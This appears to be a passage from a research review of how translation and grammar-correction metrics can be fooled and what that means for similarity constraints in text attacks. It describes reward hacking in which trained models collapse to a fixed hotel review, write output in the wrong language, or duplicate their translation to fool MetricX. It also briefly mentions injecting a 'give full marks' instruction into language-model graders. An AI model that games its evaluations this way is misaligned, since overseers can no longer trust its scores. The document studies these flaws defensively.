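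Training a translator to maximise a metric is a search for high-scoring texts, as in an attack, but with no victim model and no limit on how much of the text may change. A milder version keeps the translator fixed and uses the metric to pick one of its many translations. Researchers usually do both to get better translations, so they often find the metric's flaws by accident. If a bad translation scores highly, a constraint based on the same metric would probably wrongly accept it too.

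### A hotel review that matches any reference

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes small translation models trained to maximise one metric at a time. The models translated between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, in both directions. Each was first trained on human translations in the usual way, then with minimum risk training.

For each source sentence x, minimum risk training takes a set of candidate translations from the model, 12 in this case, and computes the expected loss

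R = Σ P(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y),

where P(ŷ | x) is the probability of candidate ŷ, y is the human reference and Δ is a loss, such as 1 minus the BLEURT score. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and BLEURT scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The expected loss is 0.31. Moving a probability of 0.1 from the first candidate to the third lowers it to 0.28, so training pushes the model that way, even if the third candidate has nothing to do with the source.

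When Yan and colleagues used BLEURT to train the English-to-German model, it produced almost the same German text for more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences. The text praises a hotel's location and helpful staff and includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). The model produced identical copies of it for 689 sentences and a version with one extra capital letter for another 386.

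BLEURT scores the hotel review 0.8693 against the reference "123", 0.8970 against "a" and 0.8341 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call a text that scores highly against unrelated references a universal translation.

The other metrics detected the collapse. The table shows how much four metrics changed during English-to-German training, up to the point where the optimised metric peaked.

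| Metric optimised | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +14.96% | −435.00% | −107.48% | −100.00% |
| COMET | +1.65% | +13.38% | −3.01% | −14.79% |
| BERTScore | +0.71% | +4.61% | +0.69% | +0.70% |

COMET and BERTScore can fall by more than 100% because their scores can go below zero. A drop of 435% would take a COMET score from 0.5 to about −1.7.

BERTScore rose by only 0.69% and peaked after 100 training steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. In the other five translation directions, it peaked after 50 to 300 steps. Training barely moved the model towards higher BERTScores, so the metric's apparent stability is weak evidence about whether bad texts with high BERTScores exist.

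Training on BLEURT damaged translations out of English, but when the output was English, the other metrics stayed fairly steady and mostly agreed with BLEURT. Most published text attacks are on English, so the hotel review doesn't prove that BLEURT would fail as badly in them. However, training on translation into English reached its highest BLEURT score within 550 steps, so this search was short too.

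### Two suspected causes and a repair

Yan and colleagues trace the collapse partly to biased training data. The English-German training set contains many similar hotel reviews, which repeat sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so a model trained on it can easily produce such text for any input. They also suggest that BLEURT's own training data, which includes many automatically generated examples, led the metric to score the same kind of text too highly.

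The first half of this explanation is better supported than the second. The frequency of hotel reviews explains how the translation model came across such a text, but not why BLEURT scores it highly against "123". Testing the second half would require retraining BLEURT on different data, which the researchers didn't do.

The second proposed cause is the metric's design, and the evidence comes from BARTScore, which scores texts by the probability of one given the other under a language model. Training on BARTScore produced English translations consisting of "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Repetition is easy for a language model to predict, so a metric based on predictability tends to reward it. Training on another version of BARTScore produced suffixes that could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score.

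As a repair, Yan and colleagues mixed the metric's loss with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the human reference:

L = λ · L(metric) + (1 − λ) · L(words).

The collapse disappeared when λ was 0.4 or 0.6. BERTScore and other metrics that need no human ratings stayed level, and COMET improved. Optimising the average of BLEURT and BERTScore also prevented the collapse, which fits the idea that word-level information keeps training stable.

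But combining BLEURT with COMET also worked, and both give a single score to a whole sentence, so the benefit may come from using two metrics with different flaws. All these repairs change the training but not BLEURT itself, so the hotel review would still pass a BLEURT constraint. Yan and colleagues also judged the repaired models only by automatic metrics, and they acknowledge that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

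### Wrong years and misspelled names

COMET did not collapse in those experiments, but choosing translations by their COMET scores revealed a subtler flaw. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) drew 100 random translations of each sentence from a model. They scored each one with COMET, using every other translation in turn as the reference, and chose the one with the highest average. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, is based on the idea that a translation resembling most of the others is probably right.

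In one case, a German sentence says that a musician called Green left a band in 1970, but the translation with the highest COMET average says 1980. In another, the Algerian president's name changes from Tebboune to Tebboene. Most of the 100 candidate translations had the correct numbers and names in cases like these.

To measure this at scale, Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in each source sentence with those in the chosen translation, then checked the mismatches by hand. Between German and English, 4.4% of numbers were wrong when they chose translations with BLEU, 4.6% with a metric that counts shared characters and words, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with the 2021 version.

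They also made small changes to a human translation and measured how far its average COMET score fell. This second experiment is more informative about constraints, because nearly all of the text stays the same.

| Change to the human translation | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of a number replaced | −0.024 | −0.011 |
| Whole number replaced | −0.064 | −0.040 |
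| One letter of a name replaced | −0.056 | −0.064 |
| Whole name replaced | −0.122 | −0.103 |
| One letter of a noun replaced | −0.270 | −0.180 |
| Whole noun replaced | −0.320 | −0.347 |
| Whole sentence replaced with an unrelated one | −1.277 | −1.560 |

Misspelling a noun lowers the score more than four times as much as replacing a number with a completely different one. Comparing the texts with human references instead of random translations makes all the drops larger, but nouns still have by far the largest effect.

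COMET scored a second correct human translation of the same sentence an average of 0.111 higher or lower than the first. That difference is larger than the average drop for a wrong number and about the same as the drop for a wrong name. A COMET threshold that accepts ordinary rewording would therefore also accept most wrong numbers. A threshold strict enough to block wrong numbers would reject many of the harmless word swaps that COMET already overpenalises.

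COMET is somewhat sensitive to these errors. In a separate 2021 evaluation, it usually scored a correct translation above a copy with the numbers changed, but a constraint needs a larger drop in score than a ranking does.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to make COMET more sensitive to wrong numbers and names by retraining it on about 61,000 translations with planted errors of these kinds and about 640,000 ordinary ones. They lowered the rating of each damaged translation by a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty, the retrained COMET was more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to the same changes in nouns, but it was still not nearly sensitive enough to a single wrong digit. The retraining hardly changed COMET's overall agreement with human ratings.

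When Amrhein and Sennrich used the retrained COMET to choose translations, the match between numbers in the source and the translation rose from 90.3 to 92.7 out of 100 for German to English, and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English to German. Ordinary decoding, which doesn't use COMET, scored nearly 96 in both directions. Adding more planted errors didn't improve the results further. They suspect that the underlying language model gives different numbers, and different rare names, very similar vectors, which later training can't easily separate.

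COMET is still a poor measure of whether names are translated correctly. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes a competition on translating names, in which the organisers combined COMET with a separate measure of how many names were right. The entrants' three approaches had similar COMET scores, but the two that used Google's Gemini translated the names better.

### Empty lines, wrong languages and old software

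*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects other cases that COMET handles badly. It mistakenly includes universal translations, citing Yan and colleagues, who found them for BLEURT and BARTScore.

The tests used the 2022 version of COMET, whose scores normally run from 0 to 1. Empty translations from English to German scored 0.335 on average, compared with 0.837 for a real system's translations. A human rater would give an empty translation zero. For most language pairs, the empty translation scored higher than the real one for about one in 400 sentences.

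An average of 0.335 would still fall below any sensible threshold, so empty text is a minor problem for a constraint based on this version of COMET. The later xCOMET is more lenient.

COMET can give high scores to translations in the wrong language. When the target language was Russian, Russian output scored 0.853, Ukrainian output 0.797 and Chinese output 0.536, while random but fluent Russian sentences scored 0.463. COMET's underlying language model learns similar vectors for the same meaning in different languages. This helps COMET compare a translation with its source, but COMET doesn't directly check which language the translation is in. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running a language detector first and giving empty and wrong-language translations a score of zero.

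COMET scores also vary with the software. The same model, scoring the same English-to-German translations, gave an average of 0.796 under an outdated version of the COMET package and 0.837 under a newer one. A threshold of 0.80 would reject the average translation in the first case and accept it in the second. Running the model with 8-bit integers to save time raised the average on the same test from 0.822 to 0.852 and made its rankings of translation systems much less accurate. Zouhar and colleagues examined 417 papers and found that at least 12% didn't specify which COMET model was used.

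Regression metrics can also learn from their training ratings to rely on features that have nothing to do with quality. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with the year of each translation written in front of it. Changing only that year from 2019 to 2021 raised the average test score slightly, from 0.737 to 0.749, because the 2021 translations in the training data had higher ratings. They suggest that someone could exploit the same weakness by disguising a medical translation as news, but they didn't try it.

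### Higher scores without better translations

MetricX is newer than the versions of COMET in those tests and agrees better with human ratings, but selecting translations by MetricX has a similar problem. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and used MetricX to choose among them, as Amrhein and Sennrich had done with COMET. The average MetricX error score fell from 1.58 to 0.66. The largest xCOMET model also scored the chosen translations higher than Gemini's ordinary output, at 85.5 compared with 82.3.

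Human raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By their ratings, choosing translations using any single learned metric was usually no better than taking Gemini's ordinary output. For Chinese to English, the translations chosen using MetricX were significantly worse. Fluency often improved in the widely used languages, but accuracy declined in most pairs.

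In one passage, a seller says an item hasn't been sent yet and will go out in the afternoon. In the translation with the best MetricX and xCOMET averages, the seller says the item isn't in stock. The human rater counted this as a serious error, yet both metrics scored this translation above Gemini's ordinary one, which was accurate but slightly clumsy.

The agreement between MetricX and xCOMET suggests that when an attack optimises one similarity model's score, a second model may not be a reliable check, because models trained on similar human ratings can share mistakes. The best method in the human evaluation averaged the rankings of many metrics, including some that count shared words or characters, and produced significantly better translations than Gemini's ordinary output.

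### Reward hacking against MetricX

Picking from 128 translations puts limited pressure on a metric, since the translation model doesn't change. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applied much more pressure by using MetricX as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight translations of each source sentence, and training raised the probability of those that MetricX scored above the group's average. The researchers had no human reference translations for the rarer languages, so MetricX scored each translation using only the source sentence.

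Training led to reward hacking, raising the reward without improving translation quality. Scores in this experiment run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. In one example, the model was supposed to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English paraphrase scored −3.08. A Chinese translation with an invented claim that athletes could train without worrying about safety scored −2.05. Liu and colleagues also report that repeating the source sentence can earn a perfect score.

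MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference. When there is a reference, it follows the translation in the same input string. A model with half a billion parameters learned to exploit this by writing its translation of every sentence twice, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. Models with 8 billion parameters did not learn to do this.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. First, they used a language detector to set the reward to −25 if the translation was in the wrong language. Second, they added 20 times a word-alignment score to the reward. This score pairs source words with translation words by the similarity of their vectors, and it falls when many words in either text are unpaired. The table shows the effect of each step on LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter translation model.

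| Training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 7.67% | 83.0 | 17.3 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 13.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 19.5 |
| Human references | 0% | 62.0 | – |

Training with MetricX alone produced translations that were nearly all in the wrong language. Adding the language check fixed that, but BLEU stayed below its starting value. Liu and colleagues attribute this to too much added content in the translations, although the original model's translations were even longer. Adding word alignment brought the translations close to the length of the human references and raised BLEU above its starting value. The newer metric xCOMET gave the model a slightly higher score without word alignment, so relying on xCOMET would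 have led them to leave out word alignment, the more useful of the two fixes.

This fix could also be exploited, because copying words from the source earns a high alignment score. The model could therefore raise its reward by mixing two languages in one sentence, and Liu and colleagues had to add a second detector that finds and masks the copied words. They also chose the weight of 20 by its effect on BLEU, because they expected the learned metrics to give inflated scores after training on one of them.

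People compared the fully repaired model with the original LLaMAX3 on two rare language pairs. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the repaired model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The full repair therefore produced real improvements, but people did not rate the partly repaired versions.

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) had already added such checks, penalising translations in the wrong language or with an unusual length for their source. Both repairs address failures that the researchers had already seen. Neither checks that numbers and names are correct, and word alignment probably wouldn't catch such errors, since 1970 and 1980, for example, have similar vectors and would be paired.

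### A reward model that falls behind

Another approach is to keep retraining the metric on translations it overrates. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, tried this using a reward model they had trained themselves as the metric, so their results don't directly concern BLEURT, COMET or MetricX. They were training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to translate casual Chinese video subtitles into English. The reward model distinguished Qwen2.5's translations from those of the stronger GPT-4o with 99.5% accuracy.

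The reward model did not stay that accurate once the translator's training began. The reward kept rising, while GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then got worse. The translator had started adding content that wasn't in the subtitles. Li and colleagues explain that the reward model was trained only on the original translator's mistakes, and the translator began making different ones as it changed.

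The method alternates between training the translator against the reward model and training the reward model to distinguish the translator's latest output from GPT-4o's. On subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating of the translations was 3.13 out of 4 before training and a little over 3.2 after training against the fixed reward model. It rose to 3.68 after the first adversarial round, then fell to 3.53 after the second. A reference-free version of COMET, however, scored the second round slightly higher than the first.

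Li and colleagues then trained the reward model to predict BLEU as well, to keep the translator closer to the wording of the reference. On English-to-Chinese news, BLEU had fallen from 33.3 to 30.1 over two adversarial rounds without this addition. With it, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4, and the reference-free COMET score also rose. They didn't test the addition on the subtitles, so it's unclear whether it would have prevented the second-round decline there.

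In the subtitle experiment, GPT-4o supplied the translations that the reward model learned to prefer and also graded the results, so its grades may be biased towards translations like its own. Three human raters gave similar scores to GPT-4o's in a separate check, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### Which failures an attack could use

A translation model in training can output any text, while many attacks change only a few words of an existing text. Most of the dramatic failures are possible only when a model can write the whole text.

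| Failure | Where it appeared | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | COMET, 2020 and 2021 versions | one digit or word |
| Wrong name | COMET, 2020 and 2021 versions | one letter or word |
| Invented addition | MetricX without a reference | a phrase or sentence |
| Wrong language | COMET, 2022 version; MetricX without a reference | the whole text |
| Translation written twice | MetricX without a reference | a full copy of the text |
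| Universal translation | BLEURT, translating out of English | the whole text |

A limit on the number of changed words would block everything in the last three rows, including the hotel review, just as it would block most semantic collisions. Without such a limit, a universal translation would be more dangerous than an ordinary false acceptance. Finding it took thousands of training steps, but once somebody has published it, an attacker can paste it in place of any input.

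Giving the metric a reference should also prevent some of the MetricX failures. A constraint uses the original text as the reference, so writing a translation twice would probably not work in the same form. It is less clear that a reference would prevent text in the wrong language. When Kim and colleagues replaced a reference with a translation into a third language, MetricX's score worsened by only 0.78 points on average, compared with 7.11 when they used a neighbouring sentence in the right language. MetricX therefore seems largely insensitive to language even when it has a reference.

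Invented additions are a concern with attacks that rewrite whole passages, because the added claim may change the correct answer. A word-swap attack can't add a sentence.

The metrics still fail on wrong numbers and names when nearly all of the text stays the same, and the evidence for this is strongest for the older COMET models. Kim and colleagues' name-swapping results suggest that newer metrics have the same weakness, but those results are uncertain. None of these experiments measured how MetricX responds to a wrong number.

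A simple rule could catch wrong numbers more reliably than a regression metric. Amrhein and Sennrich's pattern-matching program wrongly flagged only about 3% of numbers, for example when "3 pm" became "15:00". In a word-swap attack, both texts are in the same language and nearly identical, so a rule that forbids any change to a number should cause even fewer false rejections. Names are harder to protect this way because a program first has to recognise them, and spelling variants such as "Mahmud" for "Mahmoud" can be harmless.

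## A grammar-correction metric with a similarity filter

IMPARA, a 2022 metric for grammar correction, rates how well written a corrected sentence is, but the rating counts only if the sentence's similarity to the original meets a fixed threshold of 0.9. This filter works like the constraint in a text attack. IMPARA included it from the start, while Liu and colleagues had to add a similar check against invented content after their translation model learned to exploit MetricX.

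In *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025) attacked IMPARA and two older metrics, SOME and Scribendi. On each metric, a program that made no attempt to correct errors outscored ten real grammar-correction systems.

### How IMPARA scores a correction

Most faulty sentences have several good corrections, so a metric that compares a system's output with one human correction can penalise good work. Maeda, Kaneko and Okazaki (2022), in *IMPARA*, avoid this by using only the original sentence x and the system's output x′:

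IMPARA(x, x′) = Q(x′) if S(x, x′) > 0.9, and 0 otherwise.

Q is a learned quality score between 0 and 1. S is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original sentence and the output. Each vector is the average of the sentence's token vectors from an ordinary BERT model. The quality model receives only the output, so only the filter compares the output with the original sentence.

To train the quality model, Maeda and colleagues applied different subsets of a human editor's changes to the same sentence. The model learned to prefer the version with the more important changes. They measured a change's importance by how far it moves the BERT vector of the corrected sentence. In their example, changing "Town" to "town," has an importance of 0.018, and changing "offerd" to "offer" has an importance of 0.008. A change that moves the vector a long way therefore counts as important in training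 but may fail the metric's filter, which also uses BERT similarity.

### A well-written sentence about something else

Goto and colleagues beat IMPARA using only sentences from existing datasets. They collected 3.57 million corrected sentences and, for each input, found the few hundred closest to it by the filter's own similarity measure. They then submitted the one with the highest IMPARA score.

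For the faulty question "You will be interesting in this job?", the program returned "I hope it will be a suitable job for me." The similarity is 0.902, just above the threshold, and the quality score is 0.935. The new sentence is good English and mentions a job, but it doesn't correct the question.

The program averaged 0.911 over the whole test, while the best real system averaged 0.763. A rejected output scores 0 and no output can score above 1, so the filter must have accepted the program's output for at least 91% of inputs.

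The filter made the mistake in the job example, which makes the sentence a second-order adversarial example. The quality model made no obvious mistake, because the sentence is well written, but its score no longer measures correction once the filter has failed.

### Why 0.9 was not high enough

Maeda and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 because it was higher than the similarity between any two corrected sentences in CoNLL-2014, a standard test set. The set has 1,312 sentences, or about 860,000 pairs if each has one corrected version. The threshold is a reasonable precaution against accidental matches but a weak one against an attacker who searches for them. If the pairs were independent, a match rate of about 3.5 per million could still produce no matches among 860,000 pairs. At that rate, a pool of 3.57 million sentences would contain about 12 acceptable matches for every input.

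In a second experiment, Goto and colleagues used the original CoNLL-2014 sentences as inputs. The attack averaged 0.969, compared with 0.933 for the best of 14 real systems. The larger pool therefore contained an acceptable match for more than 96% of the sentences in this test set. Maeda and colleagues had used the same test set to choose the threshold.

The filter already blocks some good corrections, and raising the threshold would block more. *NLP2025 WS Shared Task 文法誤り訂正部門 ehiMetrick* (2025), a slide deck from a Japanese competition in exploiting such metrics, includes the sentence "It is a ciclical process." Correcting the spelling to "cyclical" gives a similarity of 0.892, so the correction scores 0, while the uncorrected sentence scores 0.981. If the slides used IMPARA's default BERT model, no threshold could accept this correction and reject the sentence about a suitable job.

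*IMPARA-GED* (Sakai, Goto and Watanabe, 2025) also reports similarity scores that are too high or too low. The default model gives "I like cats." and "I dislike cats." a similarity of 0.980. A larger BERT model gives a sentence containing "healty" and "emtional" a similarity of only 0.787 to its proper correction, but 0.926 to a correction that leaves "healty" misspelled.

They also found that the default filter blocked no outputs in SEEDA, a collection of real systems' corrections that people have ranked. They therefore removed the filter from their metric and left adversarial outputs to separate research. This is defensible for comparing systems that aren't built to exploit the metric. But the revised score doesn't depend on the original sentence, so submitting the same well-written sentence for every input would presumably score well.

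### A weight of 2% on meaning

SOME has exactly this weakness, although it includes a model of meaning. Yoshimura, Kaneko and colleagues (2020), in *SOME*, trained three regression models on human ratings of grammar (G), fluency (F) and preservation of meaning (M), and combined them:

SOME(x, x′) = 0.55 G(x′) + 0.43 F(x′) + 0.02 M(x, x′).

Goto and colleagues searched 1.16 million corrected sentences for the one with the best combination of grammar and fluency. They chose "The weather is mild." and submitted it for every input. For the job question, it scores 1.031 for grammar, 1.012 for fluency and 0.431 for meaning, for a total of 1.011. Even with a meaning score of zero, the total would be 1.002. On average, it scored 1.013, compared with 0.846 for the best real system. Scores can exceed 1 because the regression models sometimes predict ratings above the top of the human scale.

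Yoshimura and colleagues chose the 2% weight for meaning by trying combinations of weights in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one whose scores agreed best with human rankings of system outputs. They suggest the weight is so low because corrections share most of their words with the original, so even bad corrections rarely change its meaning. The tuning data contained only outputs that weren't designed to fool the metric, and a feature that hardly varies among such outputs can't help to rank them.

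A larger weight on meaning would protect against the attack but might make the metric worse at ranking real systems. If a real system scored 0.84 for grammar and fluency and 0.95 for meaning, the weight on meaning would have to be about a quarter before that system outscored "The weather is mild." When Yoshimura and colleagues used the meaning model alone to rank 12 real systems, its scores had a correlation of −0.52 with the human ranking, probably because a system that changes very little preserves the meaning but leaves the errors in.

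### Counting letters instead of comparing vectors

Islam and Magnani (2021), in *Is this the end of the gold standard?*, had already noticed that SOME gave 0.87 to "He He He He He He" as a correction of "He is going school." They proposed a metric called Scribendi. Its similarity filter counts shared letters and words rather than using a learned model. An output scores 1 if it is more predictable to GPT-2 than the original and has a surface similarity of at least 0.8. An unchanged sentence scores 0, and anything else scores −1. The metric sums these scores over all sentences.

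The filter blocks repeated words and unrelated sentences, but not small changes that alter the meaning. One of its two measures is a ratio based on edit distance. If an attack replaces a word of m letters with another of the same length and no letters in common, in a sentence of n characters, the ratio is

1 − m/n.

A threshold of 0.8 therefore allows replacing any word that takes up no more than a fifth of the sentence. Like the formula for averaged word vectors, this one has the form 1 − k/n, and neither depends on what the new word means.

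Goto and colleagues' attack on Scribendi replaces one word with a candidate from BERT that makes the sentence more predictable. It turns the job question into "What will be interesting in this job?" This is a different question, but its surface similarity to the original is 0.894. Perplexity falls by 1.5%, from 225.19 to 221.81, and any decrease is enough for the full point.

Each attack's score on all three metrics shows how specific it is. Scribendi's totals can range from −4,384 to 4,384, one point per sentence.

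| | SOME | Scribendi | IMPARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best real system on each metric | 0.846 | 2,200 | 0.763 |
| Attack on SOME | 1.013 | −4,384 | 0.000 |
| Attack on Scribendi | 0.794 | 4,179 | 0.587 |
| Attack on IMPARA | 0.857 | −3,957 | 0.911 |

IMPARA's filter has some use, since it rejected "The weather is mild." for practically every input, but it fails when an attacker searches for a sentence to match each input. Although the attack on IMPARA didn't target SOME, it also scored higher than every real system on that metric, because both metrics give high scores to well-written sentences.

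No human judges checked the outputs, and a pool of 3.57 million sentences may contain real corrections for some short, common inputs. These were probably few, because the IMPARA attack's total Scribendi score was −3,957, which means that at least 90% of its outputs scored −1. However, an output can also score −1 for being less predictable than the original.

Goto and colleagues also manipulated metrics that use a language model's rating. Instead of a correction, they submitted an instruction to give full marks.

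### Averaging several metrics

As a short-term defence, Goto and colleagues propose an ensemble that ranks all the systems on each metric and averages the ranks. They tested two versions on the ten real systems and the four attacks. The absolute version ranks systems by their average or total score on SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA. The relative version compares systems sentence by sentence, as *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) recommends, and adds six language-model metrics to those three.

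| | Average rank, absolute | Real systems beaten | Average rank, relative | Real systems beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best real system | 3.0 | – | 3.2 | – |
| Attack on IMPARA | 5.0 | 6 of 10 | 10.3 | none |
| Attack on Scribendi | 8.7 | 3 of 10 | 10.9 | none |
| Attack on SOME | 9.0 | 2 of 10 | 12.3 | none |
| Attack on language-model metrics | 13.3 | none | 6.0 | 5 of 10 |

Goto and colleagues correctly conclude that ensembles rank the attacks lower, since none of the four comes first any more. But in the absolute version, the IMPARA attack still beats six of the ten real systems, because its high ranks on IMPARA (first) and SOME (second) outweigh its low rank on Scribendi (twelfth).

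In the relative version, the same attack falls below all ten real systems because of the six language-model metrics, all of which rank it thirteenth of 14. The sentence-by-sentence comparison doesn't explain the drop. The attack's relative ranks on SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA are again second, twelfth and first, and by the paper's relative scores, an ensemble of only those three would still put it ahead of six real systems.

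Those six metrics are also a new weakness. They use only three language models, each with two versions of the instructions, so their scores are far from independent. The attack aimed at them beats half of the real systems in the relative ensemble, even though it comes last or joint last on the other three metrics.

None of these attacks targeted the ensemble. Goto and colleagues leave attacks on all the metrics at once to future work, so their results don't show how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who knew about it. The IMPARA attack's second place on SOME suggests that at least some pairs of metrics would be easy to beat with one attack.

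A constraint in a text attack could combine metrics more strictly by requiring every text to pass all of them, so that high scores on two tests couldn't make up for failing the third. Scribendi's surface filter would block sentences like the one about a suitable job, however high their BERT similarity. It would block fewer of the one-word changes. The attack on Scribendi averaged 0.587 on IMPARA, so at least 58% of its outputs also passed the BERT filter.

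### Replacing a text and editing one

The IMPARA attack discards the input and submits a different sentence, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often a similarity constraint fails in a word-substitution attack. A limit on the number of changed words would stop the IMPARA attack and most semantic collisions.

The attack also used the filter's own BERT model to find its candidates, whereas TextFooler computes similarity only for replacements it has already found. Goto and colleagues don't report whether the sentences they chose would pass a filter with a different encoder. Song and colleagues' unconstrained collisions for one BERT model all failed against a RoBERTa model, but those collisions were gibberish. The sentences in this pool are all ordinary English, so a fluency filter would help little.

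The number of candidates also matters. TextFooler considers up to 50 replacements for each word, whereas the IMPARA attack can choose from 3.57 million complete sentences for each input. The attack can therefore succeed even if the filter wrongly accepts only a few sentences per million.

The attack on Scribendi is closer to ordinary text attacks, since it replaces one word with a suggestion from BERT, much as BAE does. Attacks that rewrite whole passages are more like the IMPARA attack because they can also replace most of the original wording, but they usually have far fewer candidates. For example, Chen and colleagues' attack on AI reviewers made only ten attempts per paper.

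## Alternatives: entailment models, retrained encoders and language-model judges

IMPARA's BERT filter and Scribendi's letter count both measure how close two texts are, but a sentence can be very close to its own contradiction. An entailment model instead predicts whether the second text must be true if the first is. "The museum is closed" doesn't follow from "The museum is open", even though the two sentences share most of their words.

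### Entailment in both directions

In 2023, Chen and Eger, in *MENLI*, used ready-made entailment models as evaluation metrics. Such a model reads two texts together and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the second follows from the first (e), that it contradicts the first (c), or neither (n). Two texts mean the same if each follows from the other, so the metric runs the model both ways and averages:

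M(x, x′) = ½ [e(x → x′) + e(x′ → x)].

An entailment model should catch antonyms and negation because its training data includes many contradictions and it can compare the two texts word by word. A sentence encoder, by contrast, compresses each text separately before any comparison.

However, the average of the two entailment probabilities would be about 0.5 for "I love dogs and cats" and "I love dogs", because the first sentence implies the second but not the other way round. A constraint could instead use the lower probability, which would be close to zero.

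Chen and Eger tested the metrics by preparing a paraphrase and a damaged copy of each reference text and counting how often a metric preferred the paraphrase. For example, one reference says that trade has grown to more than $100 billion a year. The paraphrase spells out the number, while the damaged copy changes it to $814 billion. Nine of the 12 kinds of damage change the content, and three only make the English worse. Programs produced the damaged copies and many of the paraphrases, so the test measures agreement with those programs' rules, not with human judges.

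| Metric | Prefers the paraphrase, content damage | Prefers the paraphrase, all damage | Correlation with human ratings of translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 60.9% | 65.3% | 0.620 |
| COMET | 67.0% | 67.4% | 0.676 |
| BLEURT | 79.8% | 74.8% | 0.708 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 92.1% | 85.0% | 0.451 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 92.3% | 86.6% | 0.439 |

Random guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. In one example, a damaged sentence refers to George W. Bush as "she". BERTScore gives the damaged sentence 0.982 and the paraphrase 0.980, while the RoBERTa entailment metric gives them 0.000 and 0.951.

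The gap over BERTScore would probably be smaller in a word-swap attack. Chen and Eger compared damaged copies that share most words with the reference against paraphrases that share fewer, and found that this makes the test harder. All candidates in a word-swap attack share most of their words with the original.

The entailment metrics did little better than chance on damaged English. That is a fault in a translation metric but not necessarily in a constraint on meaning, because a good paraphrase and a sentence with a typo both keep the original meaning.

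The last column shows that entailment metrics correlate less well with human ratings of translations than standard metrics do. Chen and Eger suggest this is because entailment models learn from simple, artificial sentences such as "A girl is playing on a piano". Another likely reason is that people give partial credit to a translation with one wrong number, while the entailment score can fall close to zero, as if the whole translation were wrong. For summaries, the entailment metrics correlated with human ratings about as well as the standard metrics did.

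Chen and Eger recover much of the loss by combining the two kinds of score. Giving entailment a weight of 0.2 and BERTScore 0.8 raised BERTScore's correlation with human judgments by about 4% and its accuracy on the damaged texts by about 24%. A combined score is less suitable as a constraint, because a text that reverses the original meaning can outscore a faithful paraphrase. If the reversal scores 0.95 on BERTScore and 0 on entailment, its combined score is 0.76, while a loose but faithful paraphrase with scores of 0.70 and 0.95 gets only 0.75. As with the grammar-correction metrics, requiring a text to pass each test separately would avoid this.

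### Entailment models are also victims

Chen and Eger used a fixed set of edits and didn't search for texts that fool their metrics. Other researchers have often attacked entailment models, but as the targets of attacks rather than as similarity constraints. In Morris and colleagues' 2020 experiments, TextFooler changed BERT's answer on about 95% of entailment pairs, but on only 7% to 15% under stricter constraints.

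Those success rates don't apply directly to entailment constraints. Any wrong answer counts as a success against a victim model, whereas fooling the constraint requires a false "entails", preferably in both directions. The RoBERTa model in *MENLI* is also newer than BERT, and its training included examples that people had written to fool earlier models. Still, an entailment constraint relies on a kind of model that word swaps have often fooled.

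Later evidence on the accuracy of entailment models' contradiction labels is encouraging. In Li and colleagues' 2025 *Sentence Smith* data, people agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all the sentences that an entailment model had confidently marked as contradictions. The sample contains only sentences the model flagged, so we can't use it to estimate how many changes in meaning the model missed.

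Entailment models are also limited by text length. Most are trained on single sentences, which Chen and Eger identify as a bottleneck for whole documents. A 200-word film review or a scientific abstract is much longer than the texts in that training. If the victim is also an entailment model, the constraint may share its mistakes and reject the texts that expose them.

### A sentence encoder made of classifiers

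The Semantics-Preserving Encoder (SPE) keeps the usual cosine test but changes what the encoder learns. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) starts from the known problem that encoders place "good" and "bad" close together. A sentiment classifier has to separate these words because they lead to opposite labels.

They trained more than 40 small classifiers with fastText, a fast text-classification program, and kept seven. The tasks include entailment, film-review sentiment, Yelp reviews, emotions in short messages and the quality of questions on a programming site. Each classifier turns a text into a vector, and SPE averages the seven:

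v(x) = (1/7) Σₖ Cₖ(x).

A changed text passes if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's is above 0.95. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "This movie is so good" gives a similarity of 0.63 with SPE and 0.90 with USE, so SPE blocks the reversal. Replacing "good" with "tasty" gives 0.95 with SPE. The new sentence is still praise but hardly means the same thing, which suggests SPE may measure sentiment more than meaning.

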